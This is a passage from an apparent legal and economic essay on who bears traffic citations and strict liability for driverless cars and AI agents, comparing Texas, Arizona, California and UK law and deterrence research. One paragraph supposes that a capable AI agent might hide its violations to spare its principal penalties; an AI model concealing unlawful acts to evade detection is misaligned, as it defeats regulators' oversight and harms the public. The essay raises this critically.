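The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* changed the state's rule in 2025 to make the driving system itself the operator. The company that holds a state authorization to run driverless vehicles commercially "shall be issued any citation" for a traffic violation related to the vehicle. If a vehicle is not running under an authorization, its owner receives the citation.

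The ticket thus goes to the deployer, whether or not it built the software. A taxi company that buys its cars from a developer will be ticketed for violations caused by software it cannot reprogram. A family will also be ticketed if its empty car runs a red light on the way home. The taxi company can compare suppliers, monitor its fleet's record and negotiate for the developer to reimburse its fines. The family can do little except stop sending the car out alone, so it barely meets the condition that the defendant be well placed to prevent the violation.

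The new law also leaves a gap for less advanced cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person who will take over when prompted. A Level 4 car doesn't need that person within set limits, such as a particular city. The Texas rule that makes the system the operator covers Level 3 systems, but the rule about citations applies only to vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. If a Level 3 car speeds while driving itself, the person in the seat is apparently not the operator, and the section names nobody else to receive the ticket.

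### Whether a Texas citation amounts to guilt

A citation accuses its recipient of a violation. The recipient can normally pay it or contest it, and if it is contested, a court must decide whether the recipient committed the violation. The 2017 law settled that question by definition. Under the 2025 law, the company receives the ticket when the software runs a red light, but the section does not provide that the company committed the violation or owes the fine.

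A company could contest the ticket by arguing that traffic rules bind the operator, and that it is no longer the operator because the legislature deleted the words that made it one. Courts also tend to read unclear penal statutes in the defendant's favor.

The state could reply that a duty to issue citations would be pointless if every recipient could have them dismissed by showing that it was not driving. It could add that courts sometimes give little weight to deleted words. In *Dotterweich*, for example, Justice Murphy's argument from a deleted clause failed by one vote.

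The state's argument seems stronger for running a red light, where the penalty is small and the legislature clearly expected somebody to deal with the ticket. It is weaker for an offense such as reckless driving, which depends on the driver's attitude to the risk, and the Texas law does not specify whose attitude counts when the driver is software. Courts will not get to decide these questions if the company pays its tickets without contesting them.

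The change in wording may also matter outside traffic court. The old law made the owner the operator only for traffic compliance, while the new one makes the system the operator for purposes "including" traffic compliance, which suggests there are others. If another Texas statute places a duty on a vehicle's operator, the company might argue that the duty now falls on its software.

### The Texas crime of operating without authorization

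SB 2807 also made it a crime for a company to carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver if it lacks the state's authorization or has not given the authorities a plan for how emergency crews should handle its vehicles. The offense is a Class B misdemeanor, and each day of operation is a separate offense. It does not depend on how the vehicles drive, so a company whose vehicles obey every traffic rule still commits it each day it operates without authorization.

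The section does not mention a mental state, which raises the question of how to interpret the omission. Strict liability is much easier to defend here than for the red light, because the company decided to send the cars out and can find out whether it has an authorization as easily as the sellers in *Balint* could ask for an order form.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can also suspend or restrict an authorization, but for bad driving it must first find that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public. The law defines endangering the public as having caused, or being likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Many minor tickets would not meet that standard unless they indicated a danger of serious injury. After making the finding, the department must give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem, whereas it may suspend an authorization immediately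 if the company fails to update its documents.

### Arizona asks for a written acknowledgment

Arizona also treats the driving system as the driver, but it assigns the ticket differently. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* allows a fully autonomous vehicle to run without a human driver only if someone has filed a statement with the state's transportation department. The person who files it acknowledges that the vehicle can obey traffic laws and that he or she "may be issued a traffic citation or other applicable penalty" if it does not.

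The section does not require that person to be the developer, the fleet company or the vehicle's owner, so the businesses involved can decide among themselves who will sign and, presumably, who will bear the cost. This helps with the supply chain problem because a developer that knows its software is reliable can offer to sign for its customers. A developer with more bargaining power than its customer can instead insist that the customer sign.

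The acknowledgment makes liability without fault easier to justify, because the company has agreed in advance that it may face a penalty for what the vehicle does. Judges in the food and drug cases similarly stressed that the defendants had chosen to enter a regulated trade. The words "or other applicable penalty" also connect the company to a sanction more directly than the Texas law does. But "may be issued" does not mean "is guilty of", and an Arizona company could still argue that the law makes the software the driver.

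Arizona's protocol for driverless vehicles must also cover how companies provide contact information so that police know where to send citations, according to Counsel Stack's *Ariz. Rev. Stat. Ann. § 28-9703* (2026). A separate section, reproduced in Justia's *Arizona Revised Statutes § 28-9708* (2025), governs the transportation department's power to suspend a vehicle's registration or restrict its operation for safety reasons. A company that never files the statement in Arizona faces a cease and desist letter, while a commercial operator that did the same in Texas would be committing a crime.

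### California sends the manufacturer a notice

California's law on citations was written for human drivers. The state's motor vehicle department explained in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report, that a citation for a moving violation had to go to a licensed person and counted against their license. So officers in San Bruno had nobody to cite when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them.

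California's Assembly Bill 1777 created a substitute for the traffic ticket, the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which police have been able to issue since July 1, 2026. The notice goes to the manufacturer, so the developer is responsible for the driving even if another company runs the fleet. The Department of Motor Vehicles justified this choice on the grounds that the manufacturer is the one that can correct the behavior.

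According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer can leave a notice of noncompliance in the car with the registration papers or hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to an address the company has provided. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving posed a danger of injury and marked the notice for priority review.

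FindLaw's *California Vehicle Code § 38752* (2025), the section that AB 1777 added, sets no fine. A notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest what happened or whether it was a violation. The department reviews the incident and decides what the manufacturer has to fix. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, or if violations continue, the department can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit. The new rules also allow narrower restrictions on a fleet's size, its speed, or the places and weather in which it runs.

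A human driver in California risks a fine and a mark on his license. The notice carries no fine, but it resembles the mark in that one violation usually matters little, while a pattern can lead to the manufacturer losing its permission to drive. For the robotaxi at the red light, the immediate result is some paperwork for the manufacturer and perhaps a software fix.

A manufacturer has more to lose by failing to report a notice than by reporting it. If it doesn't submit the notice on time, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit for driverless testing or deployment. The department's memo lists no exception for a company that took care but still missed the deadline. This severity makes sense because the system relies on manufacturers to report accusations against themselves.

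### Britain protects the person in the seat

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides a driver's responsibilities among several parties. Every authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle can make a journey with no responsible person inside, a licensed operator must also oversee it. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* compare the operator's role to that of a bus company, which maintains and insures its vehicles and knows where they are.

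Some vehicles drive themselves for only part of a journey, such as the motorway stretch. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is its "user-in-charge". The UK Parliament kept that person's legal status as the driver but granted them immunity from any offense arising from the way the car drives. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, make sure children wear seat belts and not use a phone.

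The Department for Transport thought this immunity especially appropriate because many offenses about how a vehicle behaves on the road are strict liability offenses. Without it, a person who had properly handed over control could be convicted of speeding he had no part in. The drafters therefore removed strict liability from someone who could not prevent the violation. Sweet's argument about her tenants also rested on her inability to prevent the offense.

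The immunity ends if the car has prompted the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user chose to leave the car there. It also does not protect a user who has tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it should not. In a criminal case, the person claiming immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. The Act also protects a user whose car returns control too late for anyone to avoid the offense, as long as the user then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could.

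### What counts as an infraction in Britain

Under the Act, an authorized vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offense, or would lead to a penalty charge, if an individual were in control. The definition covers violations that no person committed, using the same kind of fiction as Diamantis's test for algorithms. O'Keefe's doubts about such fictions mostly don't apply here, because cars do much the same things on the road whoever is driving.

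The drafters added that one must assume nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, so the Act never requires anyone to look for intent in the software. Running a red light is an infraction, and careless driving probably is too, because courts judge it by what a competent driver would have done. An offense that requires proof of intent or knowledge cannot be an infraction. If a car drives straight at a cyclist, the regulator can treat this as very bad driving but not as an attempt to hurt someone.

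After a single infraction, the transport minister may order the authorized company to take steps that make similar ones less likely. If other road users have suffered loss, inconvenience or annoyance, the minister may order the company to make amends. The minister may also impose a monetary penalty, or suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorization. Regulations will set the maximum monetary penalty and may tie it to the company's turnover.

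None of these powers depends on fault. The Act makes one exception to the orders and penalties, for an infraction caused wholly by a licensed operator's breach of its own requirements, such as neglecting the brakes. If a company's car ran a red light after a vandal had painted over a camera, the minister could still choose to act against the company.

The sections on penalties for infractions contain no due diligence defense. The omission looks deliberate because the crime of giving the minister false safety information does have one, for a company that proves it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The House of Lords drew the same kind of inference in *Storkwain*.

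The British counterpart of the Texas misdemeanor is the new crime of using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. It carries up to two years in prison, but the accused has a defense if he proves that he did not know the facts and could not reasonably have been expected to know them. Parliament thus allowed a defense where a person could go to prison, but not where a company could only lose money or its authorization. This broadly fits Sayre's penalty test, although a penalty tied to turnover can be heavy.

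Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2026, the official text from UK Parliament still listed the authorization scheme, the penalties for infractions, the user's immunity and the new crime as prospective. The minister cannot authorize any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the government was consulting on a draft until September 9, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Most provisions on permits for passenger services have been in force since May 15, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. The Act is expected to come fully into force from late 2027, according to Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026). Until then, nobody can know how often ministers will punish a single infraction.

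### Designs that keep fault or a human driver

A French ordinance of April 2021 protects the driver from criminal liability for maneuvers that the system makes while it is properly in control. The manufacturer can then be guilty of negligently causing death or injury, but only if the prosecution proves fault. German law, by contrast, still treats a person who switches on a highly automated driving function as the driver. If a vehicle needs no driver, Germany requires it to have a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate it from outside.

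China may move closer to the British model. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) reports that a draft traffic law would make the automaker responsible for violations and crashes while a Level 3 system is active. This would fill the gap that Texas has left, but it is also the hardest rule to apply at Level 3, because the car and the person may exchange control within seconds of a violation.

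### Penalizing each violation or regulating the rate

Before authorizing a vehicle, the British minister must decide whether it can drive itself "legally". The Act defines this as driving with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so a vehicle can pass the test even if the minister expects it to break the rules sometimes. Unlike a police officer writing a ticket for a single violation, a regulator applying such a test considers how often the vehicle breaks the rules.

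Fining each infraction and limiting the infraction rate can rank companies differently. Suppose a small fleet drives one million miles a year and commits one infraction every 10,000 miles, or 100 in total. A large fleet drives 20 million miles and commits one every 100,000 miles, or 200 in total. If each infraction costs £100, the large fleet pays £20,000 and the small one £10,000, although the large fleet's cars break the rules a tenth as often per mile. If the regulator instead allows at most one infraction every 50,000 miles, the large fleet passes and pays nothing, while the small fleet has to leave the road.

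Fines per mile do reflect the infraction rate, since the small fleet pays a penny a mile and the large fleet a tenth of a penny. But the small fleet can pay its fines and carry on, which a limit would not allow. A limit, however, gives the large fleet no legal reason to prevent its remaining 200 infractions, each of which would still cost it £100 under fines.

The methods also differ in what makes a company liable. If the law penalizes each violation, even a careful company is liable when its car runs one red light in a year. If the law instead limits the rate of violations, an occasional red light is expected, and the company has done something wrong only if violations are too common. A rate limit comes close to testing whether the company's system is good enough, which is more like negligence than strict liability.

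A limit on violations per mile is harder to administer, however. An officer who sees a car run a red light can prove that violation, but proving a rate requires a count of all the violations and all the miles, and the company has most of that information. This helps explain why the heaviest British penalties for companies are for giving false safety information or withholding it. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

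"Acceptably low" is also vague. The Act does not set a figure or specify whether drifting slightly over the speed limit should count as much as running a red light. The safety principles will require vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the Act connects those principles to driving safely, not legally.

Britain uses the rate of infractions to decide whether a vehicle may go on the road, but once it is there, a single infraction is enough for an order, a penalty or a suspension. California also combines the two methods, but its officers record individual violations and the department mostly acts on patterns. Texas and Arizona require only that a vehicle be capable of obeying traffic law, and they leave individual violations to the police.

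### Which of these laws impose strict liability

A law makes a company strictly liable for a violation only if it sets a sanction for the violation itself and allows the company to be sanctioned without proof of fault. A law that only designates which company receives the paperwork does not make that company strictly liable.

The 2017 Texas law met this standard for any traffic offense that required no mental state, and it made the owner guilty of the offense itself. The British Act will also meet it once the penalty provisions are in force, but its penalty is civil and at the minister's discretion, so a company can pay without being convicted. Arizona's law probably meets it, because the company acknowledges that it may be penalized for what the vehicle does.

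The current Texas law clearly specifies who receives notice of a violation, but a court would have to infer anything further about liability. California's law also specifies the recipient and assigns no liability for the violation itself, though it is strict about late reports. Since Texas replaced its 2017 rule, none of these four places has had a law in force that expressly makes a company guilty of its vehicle's traffic offense even when the company was careful.

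## Whether strict liability would make deployers more careful

The main practical argument for strict liability is that it would prevent violations. According to this argument, deployers can take precautions against violations, and they respond to what violations cost them. Courts cannot see some of these precautions, so under a fault standard a deployer can neglect them and still win its case. A deployer that must pay for every violation will take any precaution that costs less than the penalties it avoids, and will stop using AI where violations cost more than the work is worth. Each step is plausible, but each has exceptions, some of which matter a great deal for AI.

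### Care and the amount of activity

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) is the standard economic comparison of the two rules. Shavell starts with accidents that only one side can prevent, such as cars hitting pedestrians who behave the same way whatever the law is. A driver chooses how much care to take on each mile (x) and how many miles to drive (y). Let a(x, y) be what the driving is worth to the driver, net of the trouble of taking care, and let l(x) be the expected harm per mile. The best result for drivers and pedestrians together is the one that maximizes

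a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Strict liability makes the driver pay for all the harm he causes, so he has an interest in weighing the expected harm against the value of driving. Under negligence, he owes nothing once he takes the care that courts require. He then has no reason to count the remaining harm, and he drives until one more mile is worth nothing to him, even though every mile still puts pedestrians at some risk. Both rules lead him to drive carefully, but under negligence he drives too much.

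Strict liability reduces a business's activity through prices. Under a negligence rule, taxi drivers who are careful enough to avoid liability don't include the cost of the remaining accidents in their fares, and the low fares attract too many passengers. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of accidents and people take fewer rides. A robotaxi company would also have a reason to limit how far its empty cars drive between passengers. In a negligence case over a red light, a court would be unlikely to ask whether the car needed to be on the road.

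Shavell thinks courts don't try to decide how many miles a person ought to drive because they are poorly placed to do so. He adds that people will tend to neglect anything that courts leave out of the standard of care, and gives a company's research into safety technology as another example.

The two rules also differ when victims can affect the risk. If the driver compensates every careful pedestrian, pedestrians have no reason to walk less on dangerous roads. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on both sides' care and the victim's losses can give both injurer and victim the right incentives. But his proof assumes that the victim receives whatever the injurer pays. A fine goes to the state, so it can discourage the driver without compensating the pedestrian. This gives penalties an advantage over damages for prevention, but an injured pedestrian who receives nothing still has to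 pay the hospital bill.

The model leaves out legal costs, fairness and people's dislike of risk. It also deals with harm that has happened, while a penalty for running a red light at an empty intersection has to reflect harm that usually doesn't happen. If one red-light violation in 1,000 leads to a crash that costs $1 million, the average harm is $1,000 per violation.

American courts generally reserve strict liability in tort for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. The requirement that an activity be uncommon would count against applying strict liability to AI as more businesses use the technology. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell rejects that requirement but defends the requirement of danger. On his earlier reasoning, it is hard to see why an activity should be exempt from control of its volume just because it is common.

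### Precautions that a court cannot see

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, apply similar reasoning to companies whose employees break the law. They think strict liability is usually better at encouraging what they call preventive measures, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse or a pay scheme that doesn't reward cheating, because a company knows its own business better than a court does. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only how much harm the violation caused and how likely it was to be detected.

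A court could easily check whether the pharmacy chain had tested its AI agent before launch. It would struggle to decide how doubtful a prescription has to look before the agent should refer it to a pharmacist, or whether the chain should have waited six months for a better model. A chain that has to pay for every forged prescription its agent fills has a reason to get these decisions right without anyone telling it how.

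Fault findings can also be unpredictable, and Arlen and Kraakman point out that uncertainty distorts a company's precautions even if courts are right on average. Juries may adjust their findings based on the legal consequences. Best and Donohue found that real juries were less likely to put a victim's share of fault above 50% in places where a share that high bars any recovery. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault for harm involving AI, cites this research.

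AI may weaken this part of the argument, however, because it often leaves better records than people do. A court that can replay an agent's decisions may be able to judge precautions that it could not have observed in a human employee. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts examine how a person and an AI system shared the planning of a task, and prefers strict liability as a way to compensate victims when that evidence is missing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly regards truly strict liability as a workable option for AI harms where nobody can identify a fault. Neither addresses penalties for harmless violations, but both suggest that the case for strict liability is strongest where records are poor.

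### How large the fine would have to be

In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi fleet commits 2,000 traffic violations a year, each doing $1,000 of harm on average. The authorities detect 5% of them, or 100. A fix that costs the company $500,000 a year would end all the violations and prevent $2 million of harm, so it is clearly worth having.

With a fine of $100 per violation, the company pays $10,000 a year and has no financial reason to buy the fix. A fine of $1,000, which equals the harm per violation, costs it $100,000 a year, which is still too little to justify the fix. The fix saves the company money only if the fine is above $5,000.

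A legislature could set the fine just above $5,000 if it knew what the fix cost, but usually only the company knows that. The general solution, which Arlen and Kraakman also use, is to set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. Here that is $1,000 ÷ 0.05, or $20,000. The company then expects to pay $2 million a year, which equals the harm it does, so it will buy any complete fix that costs less.

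| Fine per detected violation | Yearly cost if 5% are detected | Yearly cost if 50% are detected |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $500 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| $2,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| $5,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| $20,000 | $2 million | $20 million |

A fine of $20,000 for running a red light conflicts with the tradition of light penalties. Red-light camera tickets in many American cities cost $50 to $150, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade publication. After *Staples*, a fine large enough to change the company's behavior may lead an American court to require proof of a guilty mind.

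The best way to reduce the conflict is to detect more violations. If the authorities detected half of them, a $2,000 fine would have the same effect as a $20,000 fine does at 5% detection. But a $100 fine would still be too low, because it would cost the company only $200,000 a year even if the authorities detected every violation.

A violation can also cost a company more than the fine. Arlen and Kraakman count civil and criminal sanctions toward one total, and reduce that total by what the company already loses in the market, for example through lost customers. A robotaxi company that also pays damages after crashes should get a smaller fine, or it will pay for the same harm twice. The threat of losing its permit, as in California, may matter more to the company than any traffic court fine.

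### When more care would change nothing

Suppose the fix ends only 1,900 of the 2,000 violations and no known technology can prevent the other 100. The authorities still detect 5% of those, so at $20,000 each the company pays $100,000 a year. The company is already doing everything it can, so strict liability looks like a tax on operating and will not make it any more careful.

Shavell would reply that the tax does some good, because it makes the company drop trips that are worth less than the harm they cause and rewards safety research. A court applying a negligence standard can hardly blame the company for not using a safety feature that nobody has invented, but under strict liability the company saves $100,000 a year if it invents one. This reply is fairly strong for AI, where a violation that nobody can prevent this year may be easy to prevent next year.

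Strict liability gives a much weaker incentive for care to deployers that cannot do the research. The pharmacy chain rents its agent, and the bakery whose agent logged in to a supplier's system had never heard of the problem. Strict liability gives them a reason to choose a safer vendor, but only if they can tell which vendor is safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework to the AI supply chain and warns that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that bears none of its cost under the rule will invest too little in preventing it. If only the deployer has to pay, the developer will invest too little unless customers' contracts or their choice of vendor pass the cost back.

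### Companies that stop looking

Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) identified a more serious problem, which is that strict liability may discourage a company from monitoring its employees. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers wrongdoing that the government would otherwise have missed, and under strict liability the company pays for whatever comes to light.

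Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company with many employees. Without monitoring, five of them break the law and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each violation, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, and raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

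Monitoring can lower a company's expected fines by less than the harm it prevents, which gives the company too little reason to monitor. In a second example, monitoring reduces violations from five to two and raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in three. The company then expects to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of one. If the fine is the harm of one violation divided by the new chance of detection, it equals three times that harm. The company's saving of a third of a fine therefore equals the harm of one violation, although monitoring prevents three.

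The same thing could happen at the robotaxi fleet. Suppose the company starts reviewing its cars' recordings, which regulators can demand to see. It corrects enough errors to halve its violations to 1,000, but the share that regulators detect rises from 5% to 20%. Detected violations rise from 100 to 200, so at $20,000 each, the company's bill rises from $2 million to $4 million even though it is doing half as much harm. A legislature could avoid this by lowering the fine to $5,000 to match the better detection, cutting the bill to $1 million, but it would need to know each company's detection rate.

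Arlen was writing about employees, who behave better when they think someone will catch them. Most software does not change until somebody changes it, but a correction can reach every copy at once. Finding one error may therefore prevent thousands of later ones, which makes monitoring more valuable for an AI deployer than for an ordinary employer. The danger is greatest where the deployer's own records are the main way to find a violation. Anyone at a junction can see a robotaxi run a red light, but perhaps only the pharmacy's logs would show that its agent had accepted a forgery.

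A more capable agent could decide by itself to hide violations. Nerantzi and Sartor want agents to treat sanctions as costs, and O'Keefe considered a similar arrangement in *Law-Following AI 4* (2022). He wrote that an agent that wants to benefit its principal would take the principal's liability into account, but may prefer evading the law to obeying it if it can avoid detection. He prefers agents that follow the law directly, because an act remains unlawful even when hiding it reduces the expected penalty.

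Arlen and Kraakman propose combining strict liability with a duty to monitor and report. A company that meets the duty still pays a penalty based on the harm and the chance of detection, and a company that neglects it pays much more. California is similarly strict about late notices of noncompliance. Under a due diligence defense, by contrast, a careful company pays nothing. Arlen opposes a defense based on a compliance program because such programs are "all too easy to fake", as she told Corporate Crime Reporter in *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

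### Toxic spills in American states

Few studies have measured whether strict liability makes companies more careful. One of the best known is Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999), on chemical spills. Most states have laws that make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites. Some apply only to polluters that were negligent or worse, while others impose strict liability. The number of states with strict liability grew from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995. Alberini and Austin compared the number of people injured in spills at industrial plants in each state and the District of Columbia over those nine years. The average was about 13 a year per state.

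The first results suggested that strict liability was harmful. After adjustment for differences in industry and population, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as states without it. Adjusting for other lasting differences between states as well shrank the gap to about 40%.

Alberini and Austin suspected that having many bad spills led states to adopt strict liability, not the other way around. Earlier spills and injuries did predict which states would adopt it. They therefore estimated each state's likelihood of having strict liability and used that estimate in place of the law itself when explaining injuries. With this method, strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half. In a separate comparison among states that already had it, injuries fell by roughly 10% over five years.

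This result deserves some caution because its direction changes with the statistical method. The estimate of which states would adopt the law relied partly on past spills, but a state with dangerous plants one year probably still has them the next. Past spills may therefore affect later injuries directly, in which case the method does not fully isolate the law's effect. States that adopted strict liability after unusually bad years might also have improved without it.

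The version Alberini and Austin published in 2002 concludes that strict liability reduces both the frequency and severity of spills. But their companion study, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, found that for halogenated solvents, a family of industrial chemicals, whether a state had strict liability did not help explain the number of spills after accounting for the number and type of factories. These studies make it more likely than not that strict liability reduced harm from spills, but they are a weak basis for predicting how much it would reduce violations by AI systems.

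### Deployers that cannot pay

In the spill data, a 1% increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.24% more injuries in states with strict liability, while the number of larger plants had no clear association with injuries. In states that required negligence, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. Alberini and Austin think some large companies handed their riskiest work to small ones that could not pay for the damage. They inferred this from state totals, because their data did not identify who had caused each spill.

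They describe a similar case. In 1973, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Workers breathed air full of pesticide dust, and both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

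A deployer could avoid paying fines by putting its AI system in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. This would be easier for a deployer than for a manufacturer, since an AI agent needs no factory. If a court fined the subsidiary that ran a retailer's hiring tool, for example, the retailer could close it and start another. A legislature could prevent this by making the parent company liable, or by requiring deployers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

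If an honest small business like the six-person bakery commits one violation a year and the chance of detection is 5%, it can expect a $20,000 fine about once in 20 years. A large fleet can treat its fines as a regular expense, but the bakery will probably ignore the risk until it gets a fine it can't afford. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* argues that harsh penalties can even reduce a company's efforts to prevent violations. If a single violation would ruin the company and it can't prevent them all, it gains little from preventing some.

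The developer could take over the risk by contract. Hyperdimensional, a policy newsletter by Dean Ball, notes that cloud computing companies already promise to cover their customers' losses from low-risk uses. Ball expects that an AI company would take on much less of the risk for a hospital than for a florist. Such promises would help the bakery most if the penalty were civil, since a criminal fine is harder to pass on. But a fully protected bakery would have little reason to be careful about which passwords it leaves in old emails, so the contract should make the bakery bear part of the cost.

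### What traffic cameras show about fines

Traffic cameras are a closer comparison with automated violations, because most American states that use speed cameras ticket the vehicle's owner, regardless of who was driving. Parness (2011), in *Beyond Red Light Enforcement Against the Guilty but Innocent*, describes this as a form of strict liability for "secondary culprits".

Traffic cameras seem to change drivers' behavior. Farmer (2024), in *Automated Traffic Law Enforcement*, told Vermont legislators that red-light violations fell by about 40% in Oxnard, California, and Fairfax, Virginia, in the first year of enforcement. In New York, speeding at camera sites during operating hours had dropped by 72% on average by December 2020, according to Automotive Fleet. That figure doesn't show whether people slowed down elsewhere. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025) studied crashes as New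 York gradually introduced 2,000 cameras between 2014 and 2023. It compared places before and after they got a camera with places that did not yet have one, and found that cameras reduced both collisions and injuries.

These studies measure the effect of enforcement in general, so they cannot separate the effect of owner liability from that of the cameras, and a driver caught speeding has usually been careless as well. The federal highway safety agency has commissioned a study that compares owner and driver liability directly. The Transportation Research Board's record of the project, *Speed safety cameras*, gives December 31, 2026, as the expected completion date and describes earlier research as scarce. It cites one comparison of a few cities, in which repeat offending was more common where the owner was liable than where the driver was. But the owners paid minimum fines of $35 to $75 and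 got no points on their licenses, while the drivers paid $160 to $280 and did get points. The difference in repeat offending may therefore come from the size and type of the penalty.

Research on more than a million cars casts some doubt on how much the size of a penalty matters. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2022) used speed-camera records that followed the same cars for several years. It compared cars on either side of the speed at which a ticket, or a higher fine, applied, and also tracked behavior before and after a ticket. Getting a ticket reduced the rate of speeding by a third and repeat offenses by 70%. Higher fines added little. Traxler reports in Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers* that drivers who paid 35 euros were as likely to obey the limit afterward as those who paid 70.

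These drivers had apparently learned that the cameras worked. A robotaxi company already knows that the police can ticket its cars, so it would learn less from its first ticket. Its accountants will also notice whether a fine is $100 or $20,000. The bakery is more like the drivers, and frequent small penalties would probably work better than rare large ones for deployers like it. Arlen and Kraakman cite similar evidence that people respond more to a high chance of a small penalty than to a small chance of a large one.

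Some places let a company that receives a camera ticket for its van name the employee who was driving, so that the penalty reaches the person who can slow down. If software was driving, the nearest equivalent is to pass the fine to the developer.

### When a fine becomes a price

Some people treat fines as the cost of doing what they want, which was the "license fee" complaint in *Dotterweich*. Streetsblog USA's *The Speeding Situation in New York City Is Even Worse* (2026) describes a driver who got more than $63,000 in fines for speeding and running red lights in about three years, including $18,000 in 2025. Conduit Street's *Statewide Speed Camera Report Offers New Insights on Habitual Offenders* (2026) reports that a relatively small group of repeat offenders is responsible for the most serious speeding violations in Maryland.

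Part of the complaint is that the fine is too low, which a larger fine would fix. In Shavell's framework, there is nothing wrong with letting companies pay to violate a rule if the fine equals the harm. If the robotaxi fleet's fix cost $3 million a year instead of $500,000, the company would pay $2 million in fines and keep violating, and under this framework it would be right to do so if the fines equaled the harm.

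Most legislatures would not want companies to treat a penalty as a fee for breaking the rules. They prohibit running red lights rather than selling permission to do it, and letting an employer buy the right to discriminate would be even worse. For rules like these, the penalty should eventually stop the activity. The law can raise fines for repeated violations or suspend a permit, and a company cannot simply pay to avoid a suspension.

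Jennifer Arlen also thinks fines alone are not enough. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime* contrasts her view with that of economists who think corporate prosecutions are unnecessary if the fine is right. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) explains that law also deters by expressing condemnation, and argues that corporate liability is vital to this. The argument is convincing for crimes that employees choose to commit, but much less so for a careful deployer's violation, because there is no choice to condemn. If courts regularly condemned careful companies, a conviction might also come to mean less.

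### Penalties on systems that are safer than people

A penalty that discourages AI can do harm if the alternative is worse. Hyperdimensional argues that innovation in America has often depended on protection from liability, and gives COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers as examples. These examples show that protection and innovation can go together, but not how many of the innovations needed the protection. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a narrower concern about negligence, that holding specialized agents to a higher standard of care might lead companies such as OpenAI and Google to avoid building them.

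Shavell's argument about activity levels assumes that a company that does less of a harmful activity doesn't replace it with something more harmful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human taxi drivers commit one violation every 10,000 miles and robotaxis one every 50,000, and that each violation does $1,000 of harm. The harm averages 10 cents a mile for human drivers and 2 cents for robotaxis. The police detect 1% of the human drivers' violations, but recordings reveal half of the robotaxis'. If the fine is $2,000 for both, fines average 0.2 cents a mile for human-driven taxis and 2 cents for robotaxis.

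The robotaxi's fines exactly match the harm it does, but they are ten times those of a human-driven taxi that does five times the harm. If running a robotaxi is otherwise only a cent a mile cheaper, the company will keep its human drivers. The best correction would be to charge human drivers for the full harm they do too, but that would require a fine of $100,000 per detected violation, which no legislature would pass. It would be more realistic to lower the robotaxi's fine until its expected cost per violation is no greater than a human driver's. That would give the company less reason to prevent its remaining violations, so the choice depends on whether it matters more to improve the robotaxis or to get more of them on the road.

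Strict liability for the pharmacy chain causes less distortion because, under a rule like the one in *Storkwain*, the chain is already liable when its human pharmacists fill forged prescriptions. The remaining distortion again comes from differences in detection. If the agent's logs reveal nearly every forgery it accepts, while most of the pharmacists' mistakes go unnoticed, the chain will pay more in fines, on average, for each of the agent's mistakes than for each of the pharmacists'. The chain might then return to pharmacists even though they miss more forgeries.

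## What happened when robotaxi companies were ticketed

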